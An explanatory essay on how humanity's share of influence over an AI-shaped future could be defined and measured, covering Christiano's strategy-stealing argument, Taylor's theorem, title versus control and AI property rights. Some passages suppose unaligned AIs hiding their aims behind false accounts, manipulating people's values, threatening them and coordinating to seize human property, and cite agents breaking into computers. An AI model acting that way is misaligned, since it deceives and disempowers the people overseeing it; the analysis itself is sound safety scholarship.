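# What counts as humanity's share of influence, and how it could be measured

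## The argument that makes humanity's share matter

Humanity's share of influence is the fraction of all influence over the future that people hold, on a stated measure and at a stated date. It comes up in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence because one way to judge whether the technology's arrival went acceptably is whether people kept roughly the share they had before. But influence has no natural unit. Candidates include money, computing capacity, energy, political power, and the degree to which outcomes follow what people want, and a society could keep nearly all of one while losing most of another.

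Much of the interest in humanity's share goes back to *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals other than those its developers and users intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The hope is that at least 99% of the universe's resources will then, in expectation, end up serving purposes that people like.

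It isn't obvious that they would. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a later retelling of the argument, illustrates the worry with an investor who has $100 and mistakenly gives $50 to a rival firm that won't return it. Both now have $50, but the investor can double money every year and the rival can triple it. After five years the investor has $1,600 and the rival has $12,150, which leaves the investor with about 12% of the total. After ten years the investor's share is less than 2%. If an AI could grow its holdings faster than people could, a starting share of 99% would only postpone the loss.

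Christiano answers that people could do whatever the AI does. If people are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI, all hundred parties should end up with equal influence, leaving people with 99%. This argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption ("stealing" means copying), which is that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence has a counterpart that gives a similarly sized group of people similar flexible influence.

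Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later how to use it. Money is flexible, and so is a data centre that can run any program, but a machine that can only make paperclips is useful to hardly anyone who doesn't want paperclips. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run, whereas an AI with a fixed goal may know from the start. For most ways of gathering resources, this uncertainty needn't put people at a disadvantage. Christiano notes that an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and keep the proceeds for humans.

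Some strategies are hard for smaller groups to copy. For example, people can gain by working mainly with others who share their values, but this works less well for people whose values are less common. A majority can therefore copy a minority that does this, but not the other way around.

Holding influence also does not guarantee a good outcome. In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, pointed out that people were using the name for two different claims, the narrow one about flexible influence and a stronger one that capturing this influence would also lead to an acceptable result. Christiano had described it as something to assume when arguing that a given AI design would turn out all right. The stronger claim depends partly on ethics. Someone who thinks the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it will count losing 1%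 of those resources as losing 1% of the value, while someone who thinks one galaxy is plenty might not mind losing half. The share matters most on the proportional view, and the rest of the argument concerns whether a starting share predicts a final one.

### Taylor's theorem

Christiano credits the reasoning about 99 groups to Jessica Taylor, who had stated it as a theorem in game theory. Taylor's model has *n* players. Each chooses an action from the same list, and the world has some feature *x* that the players may not know. The actions and *x* together determine each player's share. No share is negative, and the shares always sum to one, so players can't increase or reduce the total. This is called a unit-sum game.

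The game is also symmetric, meaning that if any players trade actions among themselves, they trade shares in the same way. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is the rule they use to choose, which may involve chance.

Taylor's main result, Theorem 2, applies to any coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above one. Whatever policies the other players follow, the coalition has a reply that gives it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation, and the same reply works for every value of *x*.

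The proof is the copying argument. It treats all the outsiders as a single rival group and divides the coalition into *k* − 1 groups of the rival's size. Each coalition group picks its actions by the rival's own rule, drawing independently of the others. The *k* groups then differ only in name, so by symmetry they have equal expected shares. Since the shares sum to one, the rival's expected share is at most 1/*k*, and the coalition gets the rest.

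Suppose *k* = 100 and there are a thousand players, ten of whom belong to the rival. The remaining 990 form 99 groups of ten. Each group expects exactly 1% of the total, so the coalition expects 99%. If the rival has only seven members, 99 groups of seven leave 300 players without a group. Whatever those 300 do, their shares can't fall below zero, so the rival still can't expect more than 1%.

The formula Taylor printed for symmetry contains a slip. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, finds the same one in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. Suppose player 1 moves to position 2, player 2 to position 3, and player 3 to position 1. Under a correct formula, whoever is in position 2 now plays what player 1 played, but under the faulty one, that person plays what player 3 played. Ham proves that with three or more players, the faulty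 condition forces everyone's payoffs to be identical. In a unit-sum game, every player would then always get 1/*n*, and the theorem would be true but empty. Taylor's proof uses the condition in its ordinary sense, so the result still holds when the formula is corrected.

### How much a majority can count on

A group with less than half of the players has no comparable guarantee. Taylor's Theorem 1 describes games in which any majority coalition can take nearly everything. In one such game, 100 players each choose one of 100 actions, and those who chose the most popular action split the whole total equally. A coalition of 51 players draws an action at random and has all its members play it. The other 49 each have a one in a hundred chance of matching it, so together they expect less than 1% of the total. A group with 49% of the players can therefore be left with almost nothing, and no strategy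 helps it unless it learns which action the majority drew.

If the 49 did find out, they would play the same action and get 49%. Taylor concedes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Spying is less of a problem for the copying proof, because the majority never has to keep a secret among all its members. Each group needs only as much internal coordination as the rival already has.

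A coalition with between one half and two thirds of the players is guaranteed only half of the total. With 60% of the players, for example, it meets the condition for *k* = 2 but misses the one for *k* = 3, so the theorem guarantees it 50%. A better proof could not raise this to 60%, as a commenter on Taylor's post showed. In a game with five players, each picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the whole total equally. Two of the players form a rival pair and pick one of each. If the other three all pick blue, the pair's red member gets everything. If the three split two and one, the less popular colour has one member from each side, and each gets half. The coalition of three therefore can't get more than half of the total, even if it sees the pair's choices first.

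The gap widens with more colours. Suppose the game has ten colours and a rival group of ten players pick one each. A coalition of the other 19 players has 65.5% of the membership and still can't get more than half. Adding more colours can bring the coalition's share of the membership arbitrarily close to two thirds without improving its result. This happens because the 19 can form one copy of the rival group, but the nine left over only help the others.

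The theorem's guarantee rises in steps, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, and a coalition whose share of the players falls between two steps is guaranteed only the lower one, not its exact proportion. Near the top the steps are tiny, so a coalition with 99.3% of the players is guaranteed about 99.3%, and the difference is negligible in Christiano's case. If people held 60%, the difference would be serious. They would be guaranteed only 50%, so they could lose a sixth of what they had without contradicting the theorem.

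### What the unit has to be like

Taylor's theorem assumes identical players. The world contains people, companies, power stations and programs, so applying the theorem means choosing a unit, perhaps a dollar or a chip, and treating each one as a player. The proof then works only if equal holdings give equal prospects, meaning that swapping the names of any two parties with the same number of units wouldn't change what either can expect to end up with. If it would, a share counted in that unit need not carry over into a share of the future.

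The test applies to whole holdings as well as single units. Ham describes a weaker kind of symmetry, in which three players sit in a circle. They don't mind if everyone moves round one place, but they do mind if their two neighbours swap seats. Every seat is as good as any other. But Taylor's proof involves swapping entire groups, and in a larger circle a block of adjacent seats might be worth more than the same number of scattered seats. Two parties can therefore own the same number of units, none of them special on its own, and still differ in what their holdings let them do.

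Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, gives an example of a unit that fails to measure humanity's share. In the example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree irreconcilably about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue light. Suppose that people end up with 99 blue panels and an unaligned AI has a single green one. Humanity's share is 99% when counted in panels, but if the sun turns green, the AI generates all the energy. Someone who thinks the two colours are equally likely should therefore expect people to have half the energy on average.

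Taylor concludes that a single number can't describe power in such a case. At least two are needed, one for futures with a green sun and one for futures with a blue sun. A cautious person can still protect their share. If 60% of all panels bought are green, someone with a tenth of the total budget can spend 60% of it on green panels and 40% on blue, and will then generate a tenth of the energy whichever color the sun turns. They need to know what others are buying, but they don't need a view about the sun. Taylor extends this to parties that may disagree about which times matter or which parts of the universe are best to settle. An AI acting for people could match its rivals' mix there too.

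The money that bought the panels would have passed the test. Before the purchase, each dollar could buy either kind of panel, so two parties with equal budgets had equal prospects. Once they had bought their panels, their prospects were no longer equal. A unit can therefore be sound at first but become misleading once its holders have committed to a particular use.

In the solar case the problem is the resource itself, but the holder's abilities can also be a problem. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two broad reasons why people might fail to copy an AI with the same resources. They might not understand what it's doing, as when a hedge fund hides its methods from competitors, or they might understand but be unable to carry it out. A human Go player who knows that a program searches through vast numbers of positions still can't do the search. Taylor had noticed a milder version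 of this problem. The best action usually depends on a party's situation, so a copier needs the other party's method for turning a situation into a plan, and it's unclear how to infer that method from behaviour.

Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several of them are failures of equal prospects. Christiano considers alignment the most important. If people can build capable AI but can't build aligned AI, the capable systems will serve some goals and not others, and a human group with 1% of the resources will be weaker than an AI with 1%. People also have vulnerable bodies, so an AI can threaten them with an engineered plague that wouldn't harm it. An AI that serves whatever a given person wants can be redirected by persuading that person to want something else. AIs with explicit goals might combine easily while people, who are still working out what they want,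 fail to form 99 effective groups. The essay also considers that people may spend on the present what an AI would save, and that threats to destroy value are possible, which a unit-sum game doesn't account for.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption to Taylor's, that humans and AI are unequal. In its model, as an AI grows more capable, it depends less on people, conflict harms it less and harms people more, and its bargaining power rises. Cooperation then lasts only as long as the AI stays sufficiently aligned. The model assumes these inequalities, so the paper doesn't establish that a chip or a dollar does more for an AI than for a person, but it does show how much that question matters. Its first recommendation is to monitor how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still requires humans.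 A tally of who owns what would not show this.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on while looking into its failures one at a time. That seems fair for a world in which aligned AI is as good as unaligned AI and people control nearly all of both. Christiano adds that a large majority can also stop a minority from doing harm, an option the theorem leaves out. But the approximation has to be checked again for each unit, because "people control 99%" might be a good forecast in one unit and a poor one in another, even in the same world at the same time.

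### What a claim about a share has to fix

Such a claim can be true or false only once we know who holds the share, what unit it is measured in, what total it is a share of, and what date it applies to. Taylor's model defines all four, since its coalitions have definite members, its unit is the player, the shares sum to one, and the game is played once. Ordinary usage leaves all four unspecified.

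Humanity's share belongs to whoever counts as "people". Christiano's argument divides the world between humans and unaligned AI, so it is unclear where to put a company that has human shareholders but lets AI make its decisions. Reclassifying such companies could change humanity's measured share a great deal even if nothing in the world had changed.

The unit is what gets counted. The equal-prospects test is a way to tell better units from worse ones. Christiano uses the word "resources", which covers both panels and the money to buy them.

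A share is a fraction of some total, and Christiano's opening sentences go from 99% of the world's resources to 99% of the universe's, almost none of which have an owner today. Taylor connects the two totals in an earlier post, arguing that unless some disaster keeps everyone from settling space, the percentage of the cosmos that people can use should be close to the percentage of power they hold when settlement begins. Christiano treats the size of the larger total as almost fixed, since human decisions would shift settlement by decades and astronomical events take far longer. Even if both points are right, a person who owned 99% of everything on Earth could still own a negligible part of the universe.

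The date matters as much as the other three. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, humanity begins with 100% of the power, hands 10% to an AI by mistake, and then splits into nine groups that copy the AI and keep the remaining 90% for good. Humanity has kept its entire share if we count from the day after the mistake, but has lost a tenth of it if we count from the day before.

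## Whose holdings count as humanity's

People can hold a resource in two senses. They have title to it if the law recognises them as its owners, and they have effective control of it if they can decide what happens to it in practice. Usually the same people have both, but when squatters occupy a house, the landlord keeps the title while the squatters have control. AI agents have also taken control without title. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that had broken into another company's computers.

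### Four test cases

Suppose people own a $100 million investment fund and an AI makes every trade. The owners may not understand most of the trades. If the AI follows their instructions, and would sell everything tomorrow if they asked, they have both title and effective control, because they can still overrule the decisions they have delegated.

If the AI has aims of its own, the owners still have title, but their control depends on whether they can take the money back. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses a similar arrangement, a proposed kind of company that people own and AIs run. It notes that if the AI's goals diverge from the owner's, the owner might pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. But an owner who is making good money might prefer to keep the AI and let it spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a sort of salary. An AI that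 gets $5 million a year this way controls the $5 million, and the owners control the rest.

A right to withdraw money does little to protect owners who don't know they need to use it. An AI that hides its aims and sends out false accounts could control the whole $100 million while the owners still legally own it. According to *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, humanity loses power when it gives some up in a way that it can't reverse. This is a good test for the fund too, as long as owners who would never find out that they had lost control count as unable to reverse the loss.

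A large company with human shareholders is harder to classify. If it has a million shareholders, probably none of them sets its policy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe corporations as misaligned non-human agents that pursue goals. If we took that literally and left corporations out of the human total, we would have to conclude that people lost a large part of the economy long before AI arrived. The reason to include corporations is that shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers hire staff. People fill all of these roles, and enough shareholders voting together could change the company's policy, even if they rarely do.

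AI managers would remove some of those links. Under the proposal from Arbel and colleagues, the owner of a company gives an AI a digital key that lets it sign contracts, spend the company's money and settle its lawsuits. The AI can issue weaker keys to other AIs, such as one that only allows purchases of up to $100. The company holds property in its own name and must have identifiable human owners, so ownership can always be traced to people, but they keep control only if they can still replace the AI that has the main key.

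An AI that legally owned property would reverse the mismatch. People would no longer hold the title, but they might still decide how to use the property, because the AI might do whatever they asked. The writer Guive Assadi suggests on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*) that developers could train early AIs to hand most of their wages to their makers. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that legal freedom in general would probably cause few problems if AIs stay aligned.

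If the world contained only these four holdings, each worth $25, people would have title to three of them, a 75% share. If we count by effective control instead, people have the obedient fund, the company, and the property of an AI that does what they ask, but they may have lost the other fund. If they have lost it, their share is still 75%. The two counts can therefore give the same percentage even though they include different holdings.

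### What the law says now

No AI legally owns anything at present. Salib and Goldstein explain that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. An AI can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner can seize anything it earns.

Some US states have written the exclusion into statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws saying that AI can't have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's extends to plants and the weather (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*). A bill in Ohio would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*,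 2025).

The Ohio bill deals with both title and control, but a law could change one without the other. Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons (human beings, not legal entities). Yet the state is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. If it passed, AIs could take over many decisions without owning any shares. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose legal personhood for AI and recommend keeping natural persons in control.

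Where the law forbids AI ownership, humanity's share of legal title is 100% by definition. It would stay at 100% even if unaligned AIs ran every company in the country, so it can't be used on its own to detect a loss of human influence.

### What AI property rights would do to the count

Salib and Goldstein want to give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. They hope that profitable trade will give humans and AIs a reason not to fight. If AIs had these rights, some property would have an owner that is plainly not human, which matters for measuring humanity's share.

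In one of their examples, an AI invents a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it can use as it likes. People owned all the computing power before the deal and own slightly less afterwards. The AI can repeat the deal with more vaccines, and humanity's share of computing power falls each time, although people agree to every trade and gain from it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* assumes that people who want to keep their power can lose it only by making a mistake. In the vaccine example, they lose some without making a mistake, unless selling computing power to an AI is itself one.

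A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, an online post about the proposal, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people can keep an advantage in producing some goods. Even if AIs could make everything at least as well as people, people might still be worth hiring for jobs that AIs would rather not spend time on.

People can also get richer while their share falls. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* describes a scenario in which AIs with rights consume half of all resources, but the economy eventually grows to more than double the size it would otherwise have reached. If the economy would have produced $100 without AI rights and produces $220 with them, people get $110. That is more than the entire smaller economy, but only 50% of the larger one. This is a gain for anyone who cares about the amount people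 get, but it looks worse to someone who cares about a resource that growth can't increase, because AIs with half of all the money can outbid people for it.

Assadi makes a similar proposal in *The case for AI property rights* but doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people. People might do no work and live entirely on what they own. Assadi argues that AIs would respect this property to protect their own, but whether they would is a separate question from whose property it is.

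In the AXRP interview, Assadi says the rights should go only to AIs with goals that persist across situations, which excludes models such as Claude 4.5 Opus. AIs that qualified could earn wages and own land, stocks and bonds. People could own "basically anything except AI", much as people cannot own slaves today.

Freeing AI systems from human ownership could change humanity's measured share of property before any AI has earned a dollar. Suppose people own $100 of property, including $20 of AI systems, and a law then frees those systems. People now own $80. If the AIs count as owning themselves and their value stays in the total, humanity's share falls from 100% to 80%. If nobody can own an AI, the $20 is removed from the total, and people still own 100% of what remains. Anyone comparing humanity's share before and after such a law would have to say which total they were using.

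The law could also divide the value of an AI between the AI and its maker. Assadi suggests as a compromise that the company might keep a partial stake in the AI, and Windfall Trust suggests giving developers a share of their creations' earnings. If a maker had a right to 30% of an AI's income, a count by title should include that claim on the human side, even though the AI decides how to earn the money.

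### Who belongs to humanity

Future generations are the easiest case, since few would say that property leaves human hands when a child inherits it. Heavily modified people are a harder case. In the AXRP interview, Assadi asks why people couldn't keep upgrading themselves to stay useful in an economy full of AIs. If they did so in small steps, there would be no obvious point to stop counting them as part of humanity. Any cut-off would also make humanity's share drop when someone crossed it, even though no resources had changed hands.

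An uploaded mind, a digital copy of a human brain that runs on a computer, would have some of the same abilities as an AI. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, would count one as human. Filan adds that an upload might still be harder to improve than an AI, because the brain didn't evolve to be upgraded. If biological people held 40% of all resources, uploads 30% and AIs 30%, humanity's share would be 70% if uploads counted as human and 40% if they didn't.

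Uploads could also copy themselves. Copying wouldn't raise humanity's share of wealth, since a thousand copies would start with one person's property split among them, but it would matter under any rule that gave each person an equal portion of space.

People who adopt an AI's aims are still biologically human, and they may have both legal title to their resources and control over them. Christiano worries about a related case, in which people give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The gift reduces humanity's share. But if the same people kept the resources and used them exactly as the AI would have, a count of human holdings would show no loss.

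### When values change

Even without AI, the values that guide how people use their property would change from one generation to the next. An unaligned AI with fixed goals might therefore seem to have an advantage. Christiano's approach gives two reasons to worry less about this drift than about AI.

First, descendants who think about what they want and reach new conclusions are using flexible influence as intended. Second, Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean what someone would want after ideal reflection, which may differ from what they say they want today. If our ancestors would have accepted our values after enough thought, they have lost nothing in this sense. We have much less reason to expect that they would have accepted goals that an AI acquired by accident.

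AIs can drift as well. Assadi expects the first ones to be fairly easy to align but thinks later ones may diverge as some kinds get copied more than others. An AI with its own aims could therefore replace the obedient AI that runs a fund without any change in who owns the fund.

But human values can also change without reflection. Suppose a persuasive AI spends ten years convincing people that the universe should consist of paperclips. People still own and control 99% of the universe's resources, and they use all of them to make paperclips. A natural objection is that they have kept their share in name only.

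Asking what people would have accepted on reflection helps distinguish persuasion by good arguments from manipulation, but it doesn't settle every case. Christiano concedes that any particular process of reflection could fail, and that a person's reflective self might be selfish and opposed to their current self. It seems better to keep counting people converted to valuing paperclips as part of humanity, and to record the change in their values as a separate loss. If holding the wrong values could disqualify someone from humanity, anyone could raise or lower humanity's share by deciding whose values were genuine.

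### How people divide their share

Humanity's share is a total, so it doesn't measure how people divide it among themselves. A share of 99% could mean that eight billion people own similar amounts, or that one person owns nearly everything. The share could rise while most people became poorer.

Arbel and colleagues raise this issue when they consider the objection that their AI-run companies would come to control much of the economy. They reply that without such companies, the gains from automation might well go to the few firms that develop and own the technology. They add that governments could tax the AI-run companies and redistribute the money.

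Suppose one AI firm owns 30% of all wealth and the public owns the other 70%. The law then lets AIs own property, and they acquire a third of the firm's wealth, or 10% of the total. The government takes half of the AIs' wealth in tax and gives it to the public. Humanity's share has fallen from 100% to 95%, but the public's has risen from 70% to 75%.

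## Share of market wealth

Humanity's share of market wealth is the market value of everything people own, minus what they owe, divided by the market value of everything that has an owner. If people own $99 trillion after debts and AIs own $1 trillion, humanity's share is 99%.

Debts affect the measurement of humanity's share once people and AIs lend to each other. Suppose a person buys a $100 house and borrows $20 of the price from an AI. The house is the only real asset, so the person's net wealth is $80 and the AI's is $20. Counting the loan as a second asset without subtracting the debt would give a total of $120 and put humanity's share at 83% instead of 80%. Company shares raise the same problem because they are claims on assets such as factories and offices, so the total should include either the shares or those assets, but not both.

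The measure leaves out wages that people haven't earned yet. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that about 25% of Americans have zero or negative wealth because they have borrowed against their future pay. A newly qualified doctor with $200,000 of student loans has negative measured wealth, even though they will probably earn millions. If AI made doctors' work worthless, this doctor would lose almost all of those earnings, but measured wealth wouldn't change.

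### Why wealth is an obvious choice

Different kinds of wealth can be added together because they all have a price. Land worth $3 and shares worth $5 make $8, whereas there is no obvious way to add three votes to five computer chips. An owner can also exchange wealth for most other means of influence, including chips, electricity, advertising and staff.

Banks, land registries and tax offices also keep records of roughly who owns what. Records from earlier years can serve as a baseline for changes in wealth, but nobody keeps comparable records of how far events follow what people want.

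Wealth records are less precise than they look, though. Trammell and Patel originally gave 0.83 as the US Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. They later changed it to 0.75 because the bank that had published the higher figure took its report offline and they suspected an error. They found no direct estimate for stock ownership, so they calculated one from the totals for a few large groups. If estimates for one rich country can change that much, a drop of one or two percentage points in humanity's share would be hard to detect. Statisticians would also need a new category for AI owners.

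### Growth and saving

Shares of wealth change only when some holders' wealth grows faster than others'. If everyone's wealth rises tenfold, every share stays the same. In the earlier example, two rivals start with equal wealth, and one doubles its money each year while the other triples it. The ratio between them grows by 50% a year, so the faster one holds 98.3% of their combined wealth after ten years.

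People who start with 99% of the wealth have 99 times as much as the AI. If their wealth doubled each year and the AI's tripled, the AI would overtake them in the twelfth year. If theirs grew by 5% a year and the AI's by 7%, overtaking them would take about 244 years. A starting share of wealth can therefore remain a good forecast for anywhere from under a decade to several generations, depending on the difference in growth rates, which the share doesn't measure.

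Saving can create such a difference even when everyone earns the same return. In the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano suggests considering only the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term. Suppose people hold 99% of all wealth and devote a tenth of it to the long run, while an AI holds 1% and devotes all of it. People then devote 9.9% of all wealth to the long run and the AI devotes 1%, so the AI accounts for about 9% of the wealth devoted to the long run.

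Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics of copying. Wei Dai objected that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the future's value, especially if people would, after enough thought, wish they had saved more. On the proportional view of value, losing 9% is nine times as bad as losing 1%. Christiano replied that he shared the concern that people might not understand or care about the long-term future.

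The advantage also remains a one-time gain only if people reinvest as large a share of their returns as the AI does from then on. Suppose instead that both earn 10% a year, and that the AI reinvests all of it while people reinvest half and spend the rest. The AI's share rises from 1% to 9% in 50 years, passes half in year 99, and reaches 99% after 200 years. People still grow richer every year, and their share falls only because they spend half their returns.

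Christiano had described the general pattern some years earlier, in a deliberately simple model. Whoever controls resources this year controls what those resources produce next year. Some parties spend part of their resources and others reinvest everything, so the spenders' share shrinks until the most patient parties own nearly everything. After that the shares stay constant, so anyone who received 1% of the world's resources could expect to keep 1% for a very long time.

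Christiano acknowledged that the model doesn't fit the world so far. Extremely patient investors don't own nearly everything, and the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today. Christiano attributes this to people being the most important resource, since no owner can control the next generation of people. Whoever builds machines, by contrast, can usually own them and whatever they produce. If machines did most of the work, the simple model might become roughly accurate. Wealth would then predict long-run influence better than it ever has, and a gap in saving would matter more.

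### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from the economics of capital. Capital is everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

"Capital in the 22nd Century" argues that Piketty was wrong to think that inequality in the past tended to keep growing as the rich accumulated capital. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%, and it has limited how far accumulation alone could widen the gap between rich and poor.

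Full automation would remove the limit. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People could still work, and might earn high wages. But robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because they wouldn't need people to operate them. The share of income paid to the owners of capital would then rise towards 100%.

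Capital's share of income doesn't measure an AI share of wealth. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The title of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) indicates that a different official series is also at a record low. Pay itself may have risen, but company profits grew faster. People own those companies, so humanity's share of wealth didn't fall.

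Once AIs own capital, people's share of income depends partly on their share of wealth. In an economy with an income of $100 a year, suppose people own two thirds of the capital and AIs own the rest. All capital earns the same return, and only people earn wages. If wages make up half of all income, people receive $50 in wages and about $33 from capital, or 83% of the total. If wages fall to $10, people receive 70%. If wages disappear, people receive 67%, the same as their share of wealth. As long as people earn wages, losing wealth therefore reduces their income by a smaller proportion, and those without capital can save to acquire some.

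The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that wages would disappear. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that the capital share can rise without reaching 100%. It could reach 100% in two ways: machines could become perfect substitutes for labour, leaving people with no comparative advantage in anything, or capital could grow without limit relative to labour. The second would require the return on new capital to stay high enough forever, however much capital already exists, to cover depreciation and still persuade people to keep saving.

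Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at perhaps 3% to 5% a year. Depreciation could be much larger, because the progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, while the old rule of thumb for capital in general is 5% to 10%. An investor who wants 5% after depreciation would need a chip to earn about 35% of its value each year. If returns fell below that level, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

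This is a good objection to treating a capital share of 100% as inevitable. It is a weaker reason to expect humanity to keep its share of wealth, because AIs could still own more and more of the capital even if people still earned wages.

### Which owners would gain

Trammell and Patel say that inequality would settle at a high level after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. They are writing about rich and poor people, but the same conditions apply to people and AIs. Returns, for example, may differ because large investors can afford better advice and can buy into young private companies that are closed to the general public. In the US, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

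How each side divides its money therefore matters. An AI that kept 1% of the world's wealth in a single fund would be an enormous investor and might earn more per dollar than people whose 99% was split among billions of small accounts. People could narrow the gap by pooling their savings, which Trammell and Patel suggest governments should make easier. They also suggest requiring a minimum rate of spending, to stop those who save the most from outgrowing everyone else. If such a law made the AI in the earlier example spend half its returns, its share would stay at 1%.

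Attitudes to risk also affect shares of wealth. Consider a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and loses it otherwise. Someone who stakes everything every time has the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round, but has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Someone who follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, stakes 20% of their current wealth each time. Their wealth grows by about 2% a round in the long run and never runs out.

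Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone has the same saving rate and opportunities, it becomes almost certain over time that people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will own nearly everything. Two groups could therefore start with equal wealth and opportunities and still end up with very different shares. Averages can hide this, because reckless gamblers do best on average even though almost all of them end up broke. Trammell and Patel also note that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. An AI could follow the Kelly rule for centuries, while a human family would need every generation to resist spending the money.

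Trammell and Patel expect the winners to be human. In Patel's summary, descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably control all the galaxies, whatever claiming a galaxy turned out to mean. The essay treats AIs as capital that people own and pass on. If AIs could own capital themselves, then by the same reasoning the winners would be whichever AIs started richest, saved most and invested best.

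### Whether people would keep what they own

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that AIs that start with nothing would acquire wealth even if people owned all the capital at the start and everyone obeyed the law. Suppose an AI business could afford to pay $100 to rent a machine, but its owner doesn't know this and charges the usual $60. The business keeps $40, which it can invest. To prevent this, human owners would have to know what every AI could afford and charge it exactly that much, which would be especially difficult in new industries.

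People could try to keep up by buying a small piece of everything. Index funds do this for large listed companies, but much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms. Beren notes that even today, no fund can buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the fastest-growing firms need very little outside money, so their founders have little reason to sell large stakes.

Beren concludes that the original owners' share would shrink geometrically even if only 1% of value went to newcomers in each round. The speed depends heavily on how much newcomers get. Suppose total wealth doubles every round, and existing owners keep what they had and divide 99% of the new wealth in proportion to their holdings. Each round then multiplies the original owners' share by 0.995, so halving it would take about 138 doublings, by which time the economy would be more than 10^41 times its original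 size. If newcomers took half of the new wealth instead, ten doublings would leave the original owners with under 6%. Beren thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value today and probably did in the Industrial Revolution too, so the faster decline is the greater concern.

The main historical example is the landowning aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and within one or two centuries industrialists had overtaken them, often peacefully. This is good evidence that a class of owners can fail to keep up with a new economy, but the industrialists were also people, so humanity's share stayed at 100%. Whether AIs would gain this time depends on whether they can keep what they earn, either because the law lets them own property or because nobody notices that they control it.

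Other critics doubt that human ownership would last. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Kulveit argues that people's control of the state depends partly on its officials and soldiers being human and on the possibility of revolt. He expects AI to weaken these supports at about the same time as it replaces workers. Owners would then have no economic or military use, and the institutions that enforced their ownership would no longer depend on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on legal ownership against a superintelligent AI to writing a claim of ownership on a card and waving it at the sea.

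One reply to this worry is Assadi's argument on AXRP that AIs would respect human property to protect their own, since seizing it might damage the capital markets they also relied on. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz instead expects AIs to coordinate to take people's property while respecting each other's, which he says has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless. Assadi's argument seems strongest if human and AI holdings are so mixed that seizing either would frighten the owners of the other. It would be weaker under a system like the one Arbel and colleagues propose, in which every company must have identifiable human owners, because anyone who wanted to take only human property could identify it.

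Trammell and Patel's argument can survive these objections because it is conditional. They explore what follows if Piketty's model of inequality describes an automated world, and that model assumes that property rights last. Their conclusions about saving and returns still matter if property lasts, but not otherwise. The same condition applies to wealth as a measure of humanity's share of influence, because a 99% share of wealth is a good forecast only as long as something makes other parties respect it.

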